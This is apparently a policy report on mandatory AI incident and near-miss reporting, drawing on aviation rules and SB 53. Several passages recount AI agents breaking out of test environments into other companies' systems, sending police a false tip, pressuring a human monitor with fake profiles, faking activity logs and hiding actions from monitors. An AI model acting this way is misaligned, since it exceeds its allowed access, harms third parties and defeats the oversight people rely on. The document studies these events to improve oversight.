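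On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The full wording, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, also calls for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's own security.

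Because OpenAI's wording uses "could", an incident can meet the test before it causes harm. The wording would cover what happened at Hugging Face but not the visa applications or the false tip, because a model that fills in a public web form bypasses no security controls. OpenAI also asks for monitoring and doesn't mention reporting, so legislators would still have had to decide what a company must tell the state.

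Lawmakers had only ten days left to amend SB 53, and there is no sign that they did. The legislative session ended on August 31, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

### Three different failures

It is tempting to blame all of this on narrow laws, but the incidents involve three failures with different remedies.

The first is that the law doesn't cover the event. By July 20, OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into another company, but under California's reading of the law, it still didn't have to tell the state. Requiring reports of a broader range of events would fix this.

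The second is that the company doesn't detect the event. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to Philadelphia police, and it found the break-ins at three companies only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to review old test runs. After the visa applications in May, it didn't prevent more in August, which suggests that nobody had noticed the first batch. A near-miss rule would have done nothing in these cases, since a company can't report what it doesn't know about. The company would need better monitoring and someone responsible for reading the results. In its letter, Casar's office asks Anthropic whether anyone collected network logs from the test environments and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing them, and if so, who.

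The third failure is that someone at the company knows about a problem but the company is slow to act. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to the message board but decided the test could continue. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, after the agents caused an outage. It fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing, but the leaders of that response didn't know how significant the message board was. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

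A rule that covered degraded safety conditions would, in principle, have applied to the unauthorized internet access in May. But the people who saw it either didn't realize it was important or didn't get the information to those who would have filed a report. For such a rule to work, the law would also have to specify whose knowledge starts the reporting deadline, and the company would need a quick way to pass warnings upward.

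Complaints about delay often mix the second and third failures. Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the false tip unacceptable. The notice actually came 81 days after the tip, but Anthropic learned of the tip only nine days before the notice, so a shorter reporting deadline could have shortened the delay by about a week. The 84-day delay in the Medicare case could have come from slow detection, slow notice or both, and either would make it harder for the victim to investigate. TechRadar's contributor points out that organizations typically keep logs for 90 days, so a victim that learns of a breach on day 84 has less than a week before its logs of the breach start to be deleted.

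### Disclosure without a mandate

Much of this became public even though no law required companies to publish it. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach two days after its alert, far sooner than SB 53's 15-day deadline, and Anthropic published its three cases about a week after it began looking. The public and other developers learned more from these voluntary disclosures than they would have from mandatory reports, which SB 53 shields from public records requests. Anthropic began its review because of what OpenAI had published. In October, Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified each US agency involved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

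This is good evidence that companies will sometimes disclose embarrassing incidents, but the companies had less choice than it may seem. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI explained it. Outside researchers documented the German case. According to an earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, revealed that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organizations during a test and had created fake profiles to pressure a software project's human monitor.

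The companies also decided how much outsiders could examine. METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded, and OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, according to Mission Local. Fortune (2026) gives a shorter period, starting July 7. Both periods leave out what OpenAI's staff saw in May, which is the main evidence that the company knew and was slow to act. Anthropic gave METR wider access for its own review. The initial term is eight weeks, and Anthropic says the two can extend it.

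A TechRadar contributor counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and puts the likely total above 80. The gap doesn't prove concealment, because people can count related events as one incident or several. But his higher figure also rests on company reports and documented cases, so it leaves out incidents that companies found and kept to themselves. Because nobody can count those, nobody knows what share of all incidents companies voluntarily disclose.

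## The case for reporting before harm when the worst outcome is catastrophic

People who want companies to report AI dangers before anyone gets hurt usually appeal to catastrophe. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some harms from AI would be too large or too hard to reverse for society to learn from them afterward.
2. Observable precursors would come first. A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a possible path to a serious accident.
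3. Developers see these precursors before anyone else does, and they lack sufficient reason to share them.
4. A government that received the reports could act on them.
5. The benefit would exceed the cost.

The argument depends on all five, and each can be disputed. The policy debate has so far centered on near misses. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels. In September GovAI, a think tank, put them first among its recommendations for mandatory reporting.

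### Harms too large to learn from

Many safety rules come from accidents. When a plane crashes and investigators find a cracked part, airlines inspect that part on every other plane. This works because the first accident, however terrible, leaves nearly everyone alive to apply the lesson. It works badly for an engineered pandemic, or for stolen model weights, which nobody can recall once copies are circulating.

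Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on AI guardrails. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), warns that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, though it acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely this is. It advises policymakers to count modeling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, along with observed harms.

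The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations follow the same reasoning, requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, use this rule as a model for AI. They argue that three conditions together justify raising an alarm before harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm it leads to. Their three automatic triggers are theft of model weights, a developer's loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

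The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is a weak objection to reporting before harm, because a short run without disasters is weak evidence that they are rare. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that none of the incidents that leading labs recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose disasters strike at random, at a constant average rate of r a year. The probability of seeing none in 10 years is e^(−10r), which falls to 5% when r is about 0.3. Ten years without a disaster therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3 a year, or roughly one disaster every three years. Dividing 3 by the number of years without a disaster gives this bound, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Ruling out rates above one disaster a century with the same confidence would take 300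 years without one.

AI's record is even weaker evidence of safety, because the rate of disasters probably isn't constant. The systems of ten years ago couldn't break into a company's servers on their own, so their record is weak evidence about today's agents. If only the last two years count, the upper bound rises to 1.5 disasters a year. These figures are limits, not estimates, and a true rate of zero would also produce a decade without a disaster. The calculation therefore undermines the claim that experience has shown AI to be safe, without showing that disaster is likely.

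### Whether small failures warn of large ones

The idea that minor accidents warn of major ones goes back at least to H. W. Heinrich, who worked for Travelers, an American insurer. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that out of 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle. Many of them have concluded that the ratio is roughly fixed, that accidents at every level share causes, and that preventing minor accidents therefore prevents major ones.

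The evidence for a fixed ratio is weak. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, wrote in 2011 that he could not find Heinrich's original data, so nobody can check his ratio. Estimates also vary widely between settings. Heinrich's numbers imply ten harmless accidents for every injury, while the two estimates from Wei and Heim mentioned earlier imply fewer than five in the hospital study and up to 300 in the other. Much of this variation probably reflects what each workplace counts as a near miss and records. An AI regulator therefore has no standard ratio to use.

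The evidence on shared causes is more favorable, though mixed. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) compared near misses, cases of damage, and injuries or deaths on British railways. Only 3 of 21 types of cause appeared in significantly different proportions across the three groups. Wei and Heim also cite a 1999 study as evidence that reducing near misses can reduce harm events.

The best-known counterexample is the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its improving personal injury rate as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. But slips and strained backs have little to do with the risk of overfilling a distillation tower. Managers needed to watch for failures in the process itself, and there had been many. The US Chemical Safety Board found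 that the unit that exploded had had eight serious releases of flammable material in earlier years, and that liquid had risen too high in the tower during most of its startups.

The same distinction probably applies to AI. A regulator can't learn anything about the risk of biological weapons from a thousand complaints about rude chatbots. But it may learn something about the risk of loss of control from an agent that keeps testing the limits of its environment, because that behavior could be a step toward loss of control.

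AI incidents show early signs of shared causes. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reviewed 22 incident reports and 102 agent safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. In six of the incidents, agents had tasks they couldn't complete within their limits. Bouke calculates from developers' figures that unauthorized coordination between agents was about 47 times as common on tasks agents never solved as on tasks they did. Bouke also describes an experiment with 1,800 runs in which agents caused effects outside their boundaries only when a constraint was weakened and they had an opportunity to exploit it. When the researchers restored the constraint, these effects disappeared.

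That experiment supports reporting a degraded safety condition, such as the wrong network rule at stage (a) of the earlier example. The October 2026 federal guidance seems to reflect a similar view. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it tells developers to design controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. But these are all small failures, and nobody can compare their causes with those of an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened.

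Hindsight also makes precursors look more informative than they are. After a disaster, investigators search for warnings and usually find some. They seldom count how many identical warnings were not followed by a disaster, and a regulator needs that count to decide how seriously to take the next warning.

### From near misses to a disaster rate

Suppose a regulator receives 40 near-miss reports a year, and each near miss has a 1-in-1,000 chance of escalating into a disaster (both numbers are invented). The expected rate is 40 × 0.001, or 0.04 disasters a year. The regulator can make this estimate after one year, without waiting for a disaster, but it depends heavily on the escalation chance, which nobody knows.

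| Chance that a near miss escalates | Expected disasters a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.004 | 250 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 | 25 years |
| 1 in 100 | 0.4 | 2.5 years |

More careful counting wouldn't help much. If near misses occur at random, a count of 40 is consistent with a true average of about 29 to 54 a year, which is less than a twofold range, whereas the escalation chance in the table varies a hundredfold.

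Waiting to see whether any near miss escalates doesn't help either. After ten years, the regulator would have reports of 400 near misses and no disaster. By the rule of three, the chance that a given near miss escalates is then at most 3 in 400, or 0.75%. At 40 near misses a year, the upper bound is 0.3 disasters a year, the same bound that ten years without a disaster would give with no reports.

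The benefit of near-miss reporting has to come from what the reports contain. If an AI agent gets past two barriers and a third one stops it, engineers can test how often the third one fails. If it fails one time in 50, the near miss had a 2% chance of going further. The US nuclear regulator scores precursors in roughly this way. Bouke proposes a similar calculation for AI agents, in which the chance of an escape at each step is the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds multiplied by the chance that the boundary lets it through. An agent that tries on 10% of steps, against a boundary that fails 1% of the time, escapes on 0.1% of steps. If the boundary weakens until it fails 10% of the time, escapes become ten times as common even though the agent tries no more often.

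This method requires data on blocked attempts. Without it, nobody can distinguish a well-behaved agent from a badly behaved one behind a good barrier, and a law that requires reports only after harm would never collect it. The public record contains few blocked attempts so far. In 20 of Bouke's 22 incidents, the environment did not stop the agent, and none of the 102 evaluations published all the data that his model needs. Even complete data would give only the chance of an escape, not the chance that an escape leads to mass deaths.

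Hoefer expects that a large body of reports would eventually show which events look alarming in tests but rarely progress toward harm. That would narrow the range in the table, at least for the early steps. Counts can also show whether risk is changing. If near misses halve and the chance of escalation stays the same, the risk halves. But a more capable model may do more damage each time it escapes, so the risk could rise even if the count falls.

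### Abrupt disasters and hidden precursors

A new model might be so much more capable than the one before it that its first serious escape is the disaster. Near-miss reporting would add little in this case, because the count would stay low until then, and a regulator who trusted it would be falsely reassured. Hazard reports could still help, because a developer's tests may reveal a dangerous capability before the model uses it.

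A less extreme possibility is that precursors exist but individually look too trivial to report. This could happen under normal accident theory, which Wei and Heim apply to AI. The theory holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in complex systems because small failures combine in ways the designers didn't foresee.

Deliberate concealment weakens the argument more because it biases the evidence in one direction. Bouke points out that when agents hide their actions from a monitor that only observes, the records omit some of their attempts and escapes, so the estimated risk is too low. As models get better at hiding their actions, their developers would have fewer near misses to report, and the models would appear safer.

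Tamper-resistant logs, which Hoefer lists among the practices in the federal guidance, are a partial remedy. A law could also require reports of any discovered concealment, even if it had little effect, because one hidden action is a reason to doubt every log that shows no problems. SB 53's deception item would cover only some of these cases because it includes a condition about catastrophic risk.

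### Who sees the danger, and who would share it

Developers are best placed to see precursors, and often see them more clearly than the harm that follows, but they do not always see them. Outsiders were the first to make several of the 2026 incidents public. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also find that AI has no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses, whereas mature high-risk industries include one in their incident detection.

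A company that reports a near miss risks bad press and lawsuits, and may reveal useful information to competitors, while much of the benefit goes to other companies and the public. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what engineers knew and when, which could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A catastrophe could also cause more damage than the company could pay for, so the prospect of its own losses gives it too little reason to be careful.

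Existing US law does little to change this. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide it is material to investors. That rule doesn't cover alarming AI behavior in testing if the behavior has no effect on investors.

The industry replies that companies already share this kind of information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report.

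That warning is reasonable, but there is little evidence that the agreement has succeeded. The Forum doesn't name any of the improvements, and the Future of Life Institute found the details of how companies use the agreement unclear. So far, six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have shared information with one another, and the Forum is still exploring how to include governments. Voluntary systems can also fail to attract members. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 US railroad companies joined a confidential close-call program modeled on aviation's.

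Requiring companies to report doesn't guarantee that they will be candid, though. In *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that mandatory reports could expose companies to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, a nonprofit that advocates such a database, replies that companies could use their participation to show a court that they took reasonable care. This is plausible for a company that fixed the problem it reported, but much less so for one that carried on as before. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests safe harbors, which are legal protections from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system.

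### What a government could do with a report

Reports prevent harm only if someone acts on them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to an observable response or corrective action. Many of those reports presumably went to public databases, whose operators can't order a company to act, so the finding may not apply to reports made to regulators. But the Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about governments, that setting up a system to receive reports doesn't give them the capacity to respond.

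Responding to AI incidents is also technically hard. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that more than 400 participants discussed the difficulties at a May 2026 workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators can struggle to reproduce what it did. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent with access to many other services.

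Supporters of reporting argue that governments should build this capacity. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous life sciences research as a "security-critical" sector, and proposes a compulsory incident system to counter threats to national security. GovAI's brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote, goes into more detail about what should accompany a report. It recommends that policymakers:

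1. Expand mandatory reporting to include near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source.
5. Specify what data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbors.
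7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and make sure that the industry shares the lessons.

Most of this list concerns the quality of reports and what happens after they are filed, not what triggers them. GovAI observes that even the EU, which OpenAI notified about the Hugging Face breach, doesn't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Adding near misses to such a system would give officials more reports to read but lead to little further action.

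An agency can warn other developers about a weakness without any power over them, but it may need stronger powers to stop an imminent disaster. Current proposals differ on this. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity to the Department of Commerce, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours. Notifying Congress doesn't contain an escaped agent, whereas under a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Baker Botts, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such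 a risk if it were imminent. The draft therefore links a report made before harm to a power to act on it.

### Whether the benefit exceeds the cost

The invented numbers from the table show how uncertain the benefit is. Suppose there would be 0.04 disasters a year, each causing $1 billion in damage, and reports let the government prevent one in twenty. That avoids 0.002 disasters a year, so the reports are worth $2 million a year. If the escalation chance is 1 in 10,000 instead, they are worth $200,000 a year, and if it is 1 in 100, they are worth $20 million. Nobody has measured that chance, so the law could be worth much more than it costs or much less.

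Supporters can answer that $1 billion is far too low for a catastrophe. At $1 trillion, every figure is a thousand times larger and almost any reporting system pays for itself. But an argument that can justify any amount of paperwork should arouse some suspicion, and the critics have a good reply because they worry about more than the expense. Thierer expects overly broad mandates to produce low-value information, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a large volume of reports could hide the ones that matter. If an agency misses a serious warning because it is reading hundreds of trivial ones, the share of disasters that reports prevent could fall to zero, and reporting would then have no benefit however large the disaster.

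The catastrophe argument therefore justifies a narrower requirement than some of its supporters want. It favors compulsory reports of a few precursors that could lead to mass harm, but gives little reason to report every near miss. Moran's bill roughly follows this approach. Its list includes stolen weights, attempts to evade human oversight, and capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. The Future Society would also require reports of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but leave near misses voluntary. GovAI's recommendation is broader, although it reserves independent investigation for serious cases. The Forum wants definitions that companies can apply consistently and that refer to concrete thresholds or categories of harm. A short list could meet that standard, though the Forum generally prefers voluntary channels for precursors.

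A short list can miss incidents too. When Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents, the criteria excluded an alleged plot involving the poison ricin as not needing an international response, although the researchers had labeled it a near miss. The comparison with disease reporting is also limited, because a laboratory can confirm a case of smallpox but no equivalent test exists for whether a model tried to evade human oversight.

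## Near misses in aviation, mandatory and voluntary

Aviation regulators have spent decades collecting reports of accidents that almost happened. European law requires pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers to report certain events even if no one was hurt. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential, voluntary reporting system for people in aviation. People who want AI companies to report near misses often cite aviation as their model, but they don't always say which system they mean.

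### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) covers most civil aviation in the EU. It defines an "occurrence" as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft, the people on board or anyone else, or that could do so "if not corrected or addressed". This includes accidents, near misses and many hazards. For example, a crack that a mechanic finds in a parked plane is an occurrence because the plane would be in danger if nobody repaired it.

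People must report an occurrence that fits this definition only if it may pose a significant risk and falls into a set category. The European Commission spelled out the categories as detailed lists in Regulation 2015/1018, and *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022), a compilation by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, reproduces them. Separate lists cover flying, maintenance and manufacturing, air traffic services, and airports, and a simpler one covers light aircraft, gliders and balloons. The lists include hard landings, bird strikes, contaminated fuel and the discovery of a stowaway.

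A report then goes through these steps:

1. The person involved reports the occurrence within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, usually to their employer. If they don't trust the employer's system, they can go to the national authority or EASA instead.
2. The employer sends the details to the authority within 72 hours of learning of the occurrence.
3. The employer analyzes what happened. If it finds a safety risk, it sends the authority any preliminary results and planned fixes within 30 days of the original report, and final results normally within three months.
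4. The authority monitors the fixes and must make sure the employer does more if they are inadequate.
5. The authority adds the report, without anyone's name, to a European database open to aviation regulators and accident investigators across the EU.

The duty in step 1 falls on individuals, such as the captain, the mechanic or the person who loads the baggage. Each person's deadline runs from when that person learns of the event. AI laws put the duty on the company, which raises the question of whose knowledge starts the deadline. If a comparable rule had listed agents reaching the internet as a reportable event, the engineers at OpenAI who saw it happen in May 2026 would each have had three days to report it.

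The Commission's guidance, included in EASA's compilation, also covers problems that nobody notices at the time. If flight-data software reveals a dangerous landing approach weeks later, the 72 hours start when the potential reporter hears about it. For a manufacturer investigating a possible defect, the 72 hours start when its internal process identifies a possibly unsafe condition. This is fair to the manufacturer, but a slow internal process also delays the deadline.

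### Scoring how close the accident came

Employers and authorities must classify each occurrence by risk, and the EU has a common scheme for doing so. The classification is based on the worst likely accident that could have followed, not on what actually happened. A letter shows how severe that accident would have been, up to X for one that could have killed more than 100 people. A number from 0 to 9 shows how much protection against it was left.

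The scheme has eight barriers, each with a weight from 1 to 5. The analyst finds the barrier that stopped the event, adds its weight to the weights of the barriers that would have come after it, and converts the total into the number. Suppose two airliners with more than 100 seats each are on course to collide, and every later barrier is still in place:

| What prevented the collision | Weights that count | Total | Score |
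|---|---|---|---|
| The controller noticed and redirected one plane | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 | 7 | X4 |
| A warning device told the crews what to do | 3 + 1 + 1 | 5 | X3 |
| A crew saw the other plane at the last moment | 1 + 1 | 2 | X1 |
| Nothing, and the planes collided | None | 0 | X0 |

One of the barriers includes "providence". The weights are fixed numbers rather than measured failure rates, so the score ranks near misses but does not give the chance that one becomes a disaster.

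For AI law, when the score is assigned matters more than how it is calculated. The pilot reports first, and analysts then judge how bad the accident might have been. SB 53's deception item reverses this order, because a developer has no duty to report an episode until it decides that the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

### How a list makes a near miss checkable

One of the listed items reads, in full, "ACAS RA (Airborne Collision Avoidance System, Resolution Advisory)". This onboard system tracks the transponders of nearby planes. If it calculates that another plane will soon come too close, it issues an advisory telling the pilot to climb, descend or otherwise change vertical speed.

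With this item, the crew only have to know whether the device issued an advisory. Otherwise they would have to judge whether they had nearly collided with another plane, and two honest pilots could disagree about that. The same item is on the list for air traffic services, and EASA's compilation says that when people from different organizations know of the same reportable occurrence, each must report it. A pilot who doesn't report an advisory therefore risks being contradicted by a controller or the other crew. The drawback is that some reports will concern planes that would have passed each other safely.

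Other items leave more to the reporter's judgment. A ground-proximity warning counts only if it is "genuine", and many items apply only if the event "has or could have endangered" someone. Under the Commission's guidance, a person who doesn't report because they decided nobody was in danger may not have broken the rule. An authority would find it hard to prove that they had, which makes these items close to voluntary in practice. The lists also aren't completely closed, since one item covers any occurrence in which human performance could have contributed to an accident.

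American law also relies on these advisories. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, requires operators to report an advisory immediately if the plane was on an instrument flight plan and following the advisory was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision. This excludes harmless advisories, but it requires operators to judge whether the risk was substantial, which the European wording avoids.

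### The voluntary channel and "just culture"

European airlines and authorities must also run a voluntary system for events that aren't on the lists and for people who have no duty to report. Employees can choose whether to report, but a company that receives a report must pass it on if the event may involve an actual or potential safety risk.

The regulation protects people who report, under a principle called "just culture". Employers may not penalize employees for what a report reveals. Governments may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law can override this. Nobody may use the reports to assign blame or liability. These protections don't cover willful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

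In 2001 Denmark gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported promptly, while keeping a penalty for failing to report. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, reports of planes flying too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50 in the first year. Controllers had probably been hiding most of these events, even though the law already required reports, since they are unlikely to have become three times as careless in a year.

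### NASA's confidential system

The American system began after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. It can alert the FAA and the industry to a danger but can't order anyone to fix it.

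In return for a report to NASA within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine a pilot or suspend their license for breaking a rule by accident, even if it learns of the violation in some other way. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

### Whether the reports made flying safer

The experiences of the two crews in 1974 show that a near miss can reveal how to prevent a later accident. It is much harder to show that either reporting system has reduced the number of accidents.

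The FAA also responded to the TWA crash by requiring large airliners to carry devices that warn of approaching terrain, and that rule took effect just before NASA's system opened. Any later fall in crashes into mountains could be due to the devices, the reports or both. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group, calculated that the risk of death on American airlines fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. By then NASA had been collecting reports for more than 20 years, and airlines had introduced new equipment, training and procedures during that decade.

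The European record is no clearer. According to the preamble to the 2014 regulation, the rate of fatal accidents had stayed "fairly constant" over the previous decade, although a 2003 directive already required member states to collect reports. This is weak evidence that reporting fails, because the rate was already low and might have been higher without the reports. But it gives lawmakers little reason to expect mandatory reporting to reduce accidents sharply.

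*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) provides a more direct test. It compares the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007 to see which kinds of experience were followed by fewer accidents. Airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear sign of serious danger. The study didn't compare reporting systems, but it suggests that recording a near miss does little if the people who read the record don't recognize the danger.

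Even an obvious danger doesn't guarantee a quick response. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided when one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted its collision-avoidance device. In July 2002, two planes collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew did the same. International rules did not make clear until after the collision that pilots must follow the device.

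Aviation provides good evidence that protecting people who report incidents leads to more reports, and fairly good evidence that near misses contain useful lessons. The evidence that a reporting mandate by itself prevents accidents is weak, mainly because nobody has been able to separate its effect from those of other changes that made flying safer.

### The federal definition of a control near-miss

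AI has no European-style list of reportable events. The nearest equivalent is the guidance that three federal bodies issued in October 2026: CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency; the National Security Agency (NSA); and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guidance is for organizations that train and test highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

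The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit" policies, controls or security measures set by its operator. National Law Review summarizes a control near-miss as an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident but didn't become one.

"Imminent" covers an agent that is about to break out, but "reasonably foreseeable" covers far more, because the guidance itself advises developers to expect agents to exploit misconfigurations. A developer that accepts this advice can hardly claim it couldn't foresee what an agent might do with an open network connection.

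The word "implicit" also widens the definition. An operator is unlikely to have written a rule against its model sending the police false tips about a murder, even though it clearly wouldn't want that. But a company may have to decide after the event what its unwritten policy was, and it has a conflict of interest in doing so.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. If someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, a technique called prompt injection, the guidance treats the action as instructed. The same applies to a model in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor. In the example of the agent in a supposedly isolated test environment, this makes a large difference:

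| Stage | Agent acts on its own | Agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A wrong setting opens the network | Probably a near-miss, if a capable agent runs there | Not applicable, since no agent has acted |
| (b) Agent tries to get out, monitor stops it | Near-miss, or an incident if the attempt itself compromised a control | Excluded, though the opening may still be a near-miss |
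| (c) Agent enters an outside company's system, changes nothing | Incident | Excluded |
| (d) Agent deletes customer records | Incident | Excluded |

Stage (c) was hard to classify by harm, but under the definition in the middle column it is an incident because the agent broke its operator's controls, whether or not the intrusion counts as damage. The definition also puts stages (c) and (d) in the same category, so a regulator using it would need a separate way to rank severity.

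The exclusion in the last column exists because cybersecurity rules already cover attacks, and because a company needs to investigate differently when its own model was the source of the problem. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that different causes may call for different investigations even when the results look similar.

Security companies have criticized it, though they sell products for stopping attacks. The executive who wrote for TechRadar calls it a blind spot. An article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust argues that the distinction is hard to apply because investigators often don't know an agent's intent when an incident occurs. Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays the article in Arabic.

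That objection is serious if the definition ever becomes a legal trigger. A company with 72 hours to report might need weeks to discover whether its agent had read a hidden instruction, and until then it could say it didn't know whether it had anything to report. Aviation avoids this problem because a collision-avoidance advisory is reportable whatever caused it. Its lists of reportable events also include hijackings and laser attacks. An AI rule could likewise depend on what the agent did and leave the cause to the follow-up report.

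### What a list for AI agents might look like

The items below are illustrations and don't come from any law or proposal. Like the collision-avoidance item, each is meant to replace a judgment about danger with a fact that someone can look up.

1. *Illustration:* An agent connects, or tries to connect, to a computer that isn't on the list of destinations its operator approved in writing before the run.
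2. *Illustration:* An agent uses a password, key or other credential that nobody gave it for the task.
3. *Illustration:* An agent deletes or falsifies a record of its own actions, or disables a program that monitors it.

The first item would cover stages (b), (c) and (d), and an inspector could check it against the network logs. The second would probably apply from stage (c), depending on how the agent got in. The third would have covered the faked activity logs that METR found after the Hugging Face breach, without anyone having to decide whether catastrophic risk had increased. None of them covers stage (a), because no agent has acted at that point.

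Such a list would still miss a lot. In the UK AI Security Institute's test mentioned earlier, agents took unauthorized actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, but the maintainer refused it. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agent may not have connected to anything off limits, in which case the first item wouldn't apply. Another item could cover uninvited contact with real people, but someone would have to judge which contacts the task called for.

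Even under a better-drafted rule, an AI developer could influence what gets reported in a way that an airline can't. Collision-avoidance devices follow a common technical standard, and an airline can't make its own less sensitive to reduce reports. An AI developer writes its own list of approved destinations and chooses its own monitoring software. If it approves the whole internet, its agents can never break the first rule. A regulator would therefore need to set minimum standards for the list and the logs before it could rely on the reports.

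### Whether near misses should be voluntary

Several groups want a hybrid system, in which companies must report serious harm but can choose whether to report near misses. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes The Future Society's version. Companies would have to report high-consequence events, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary.

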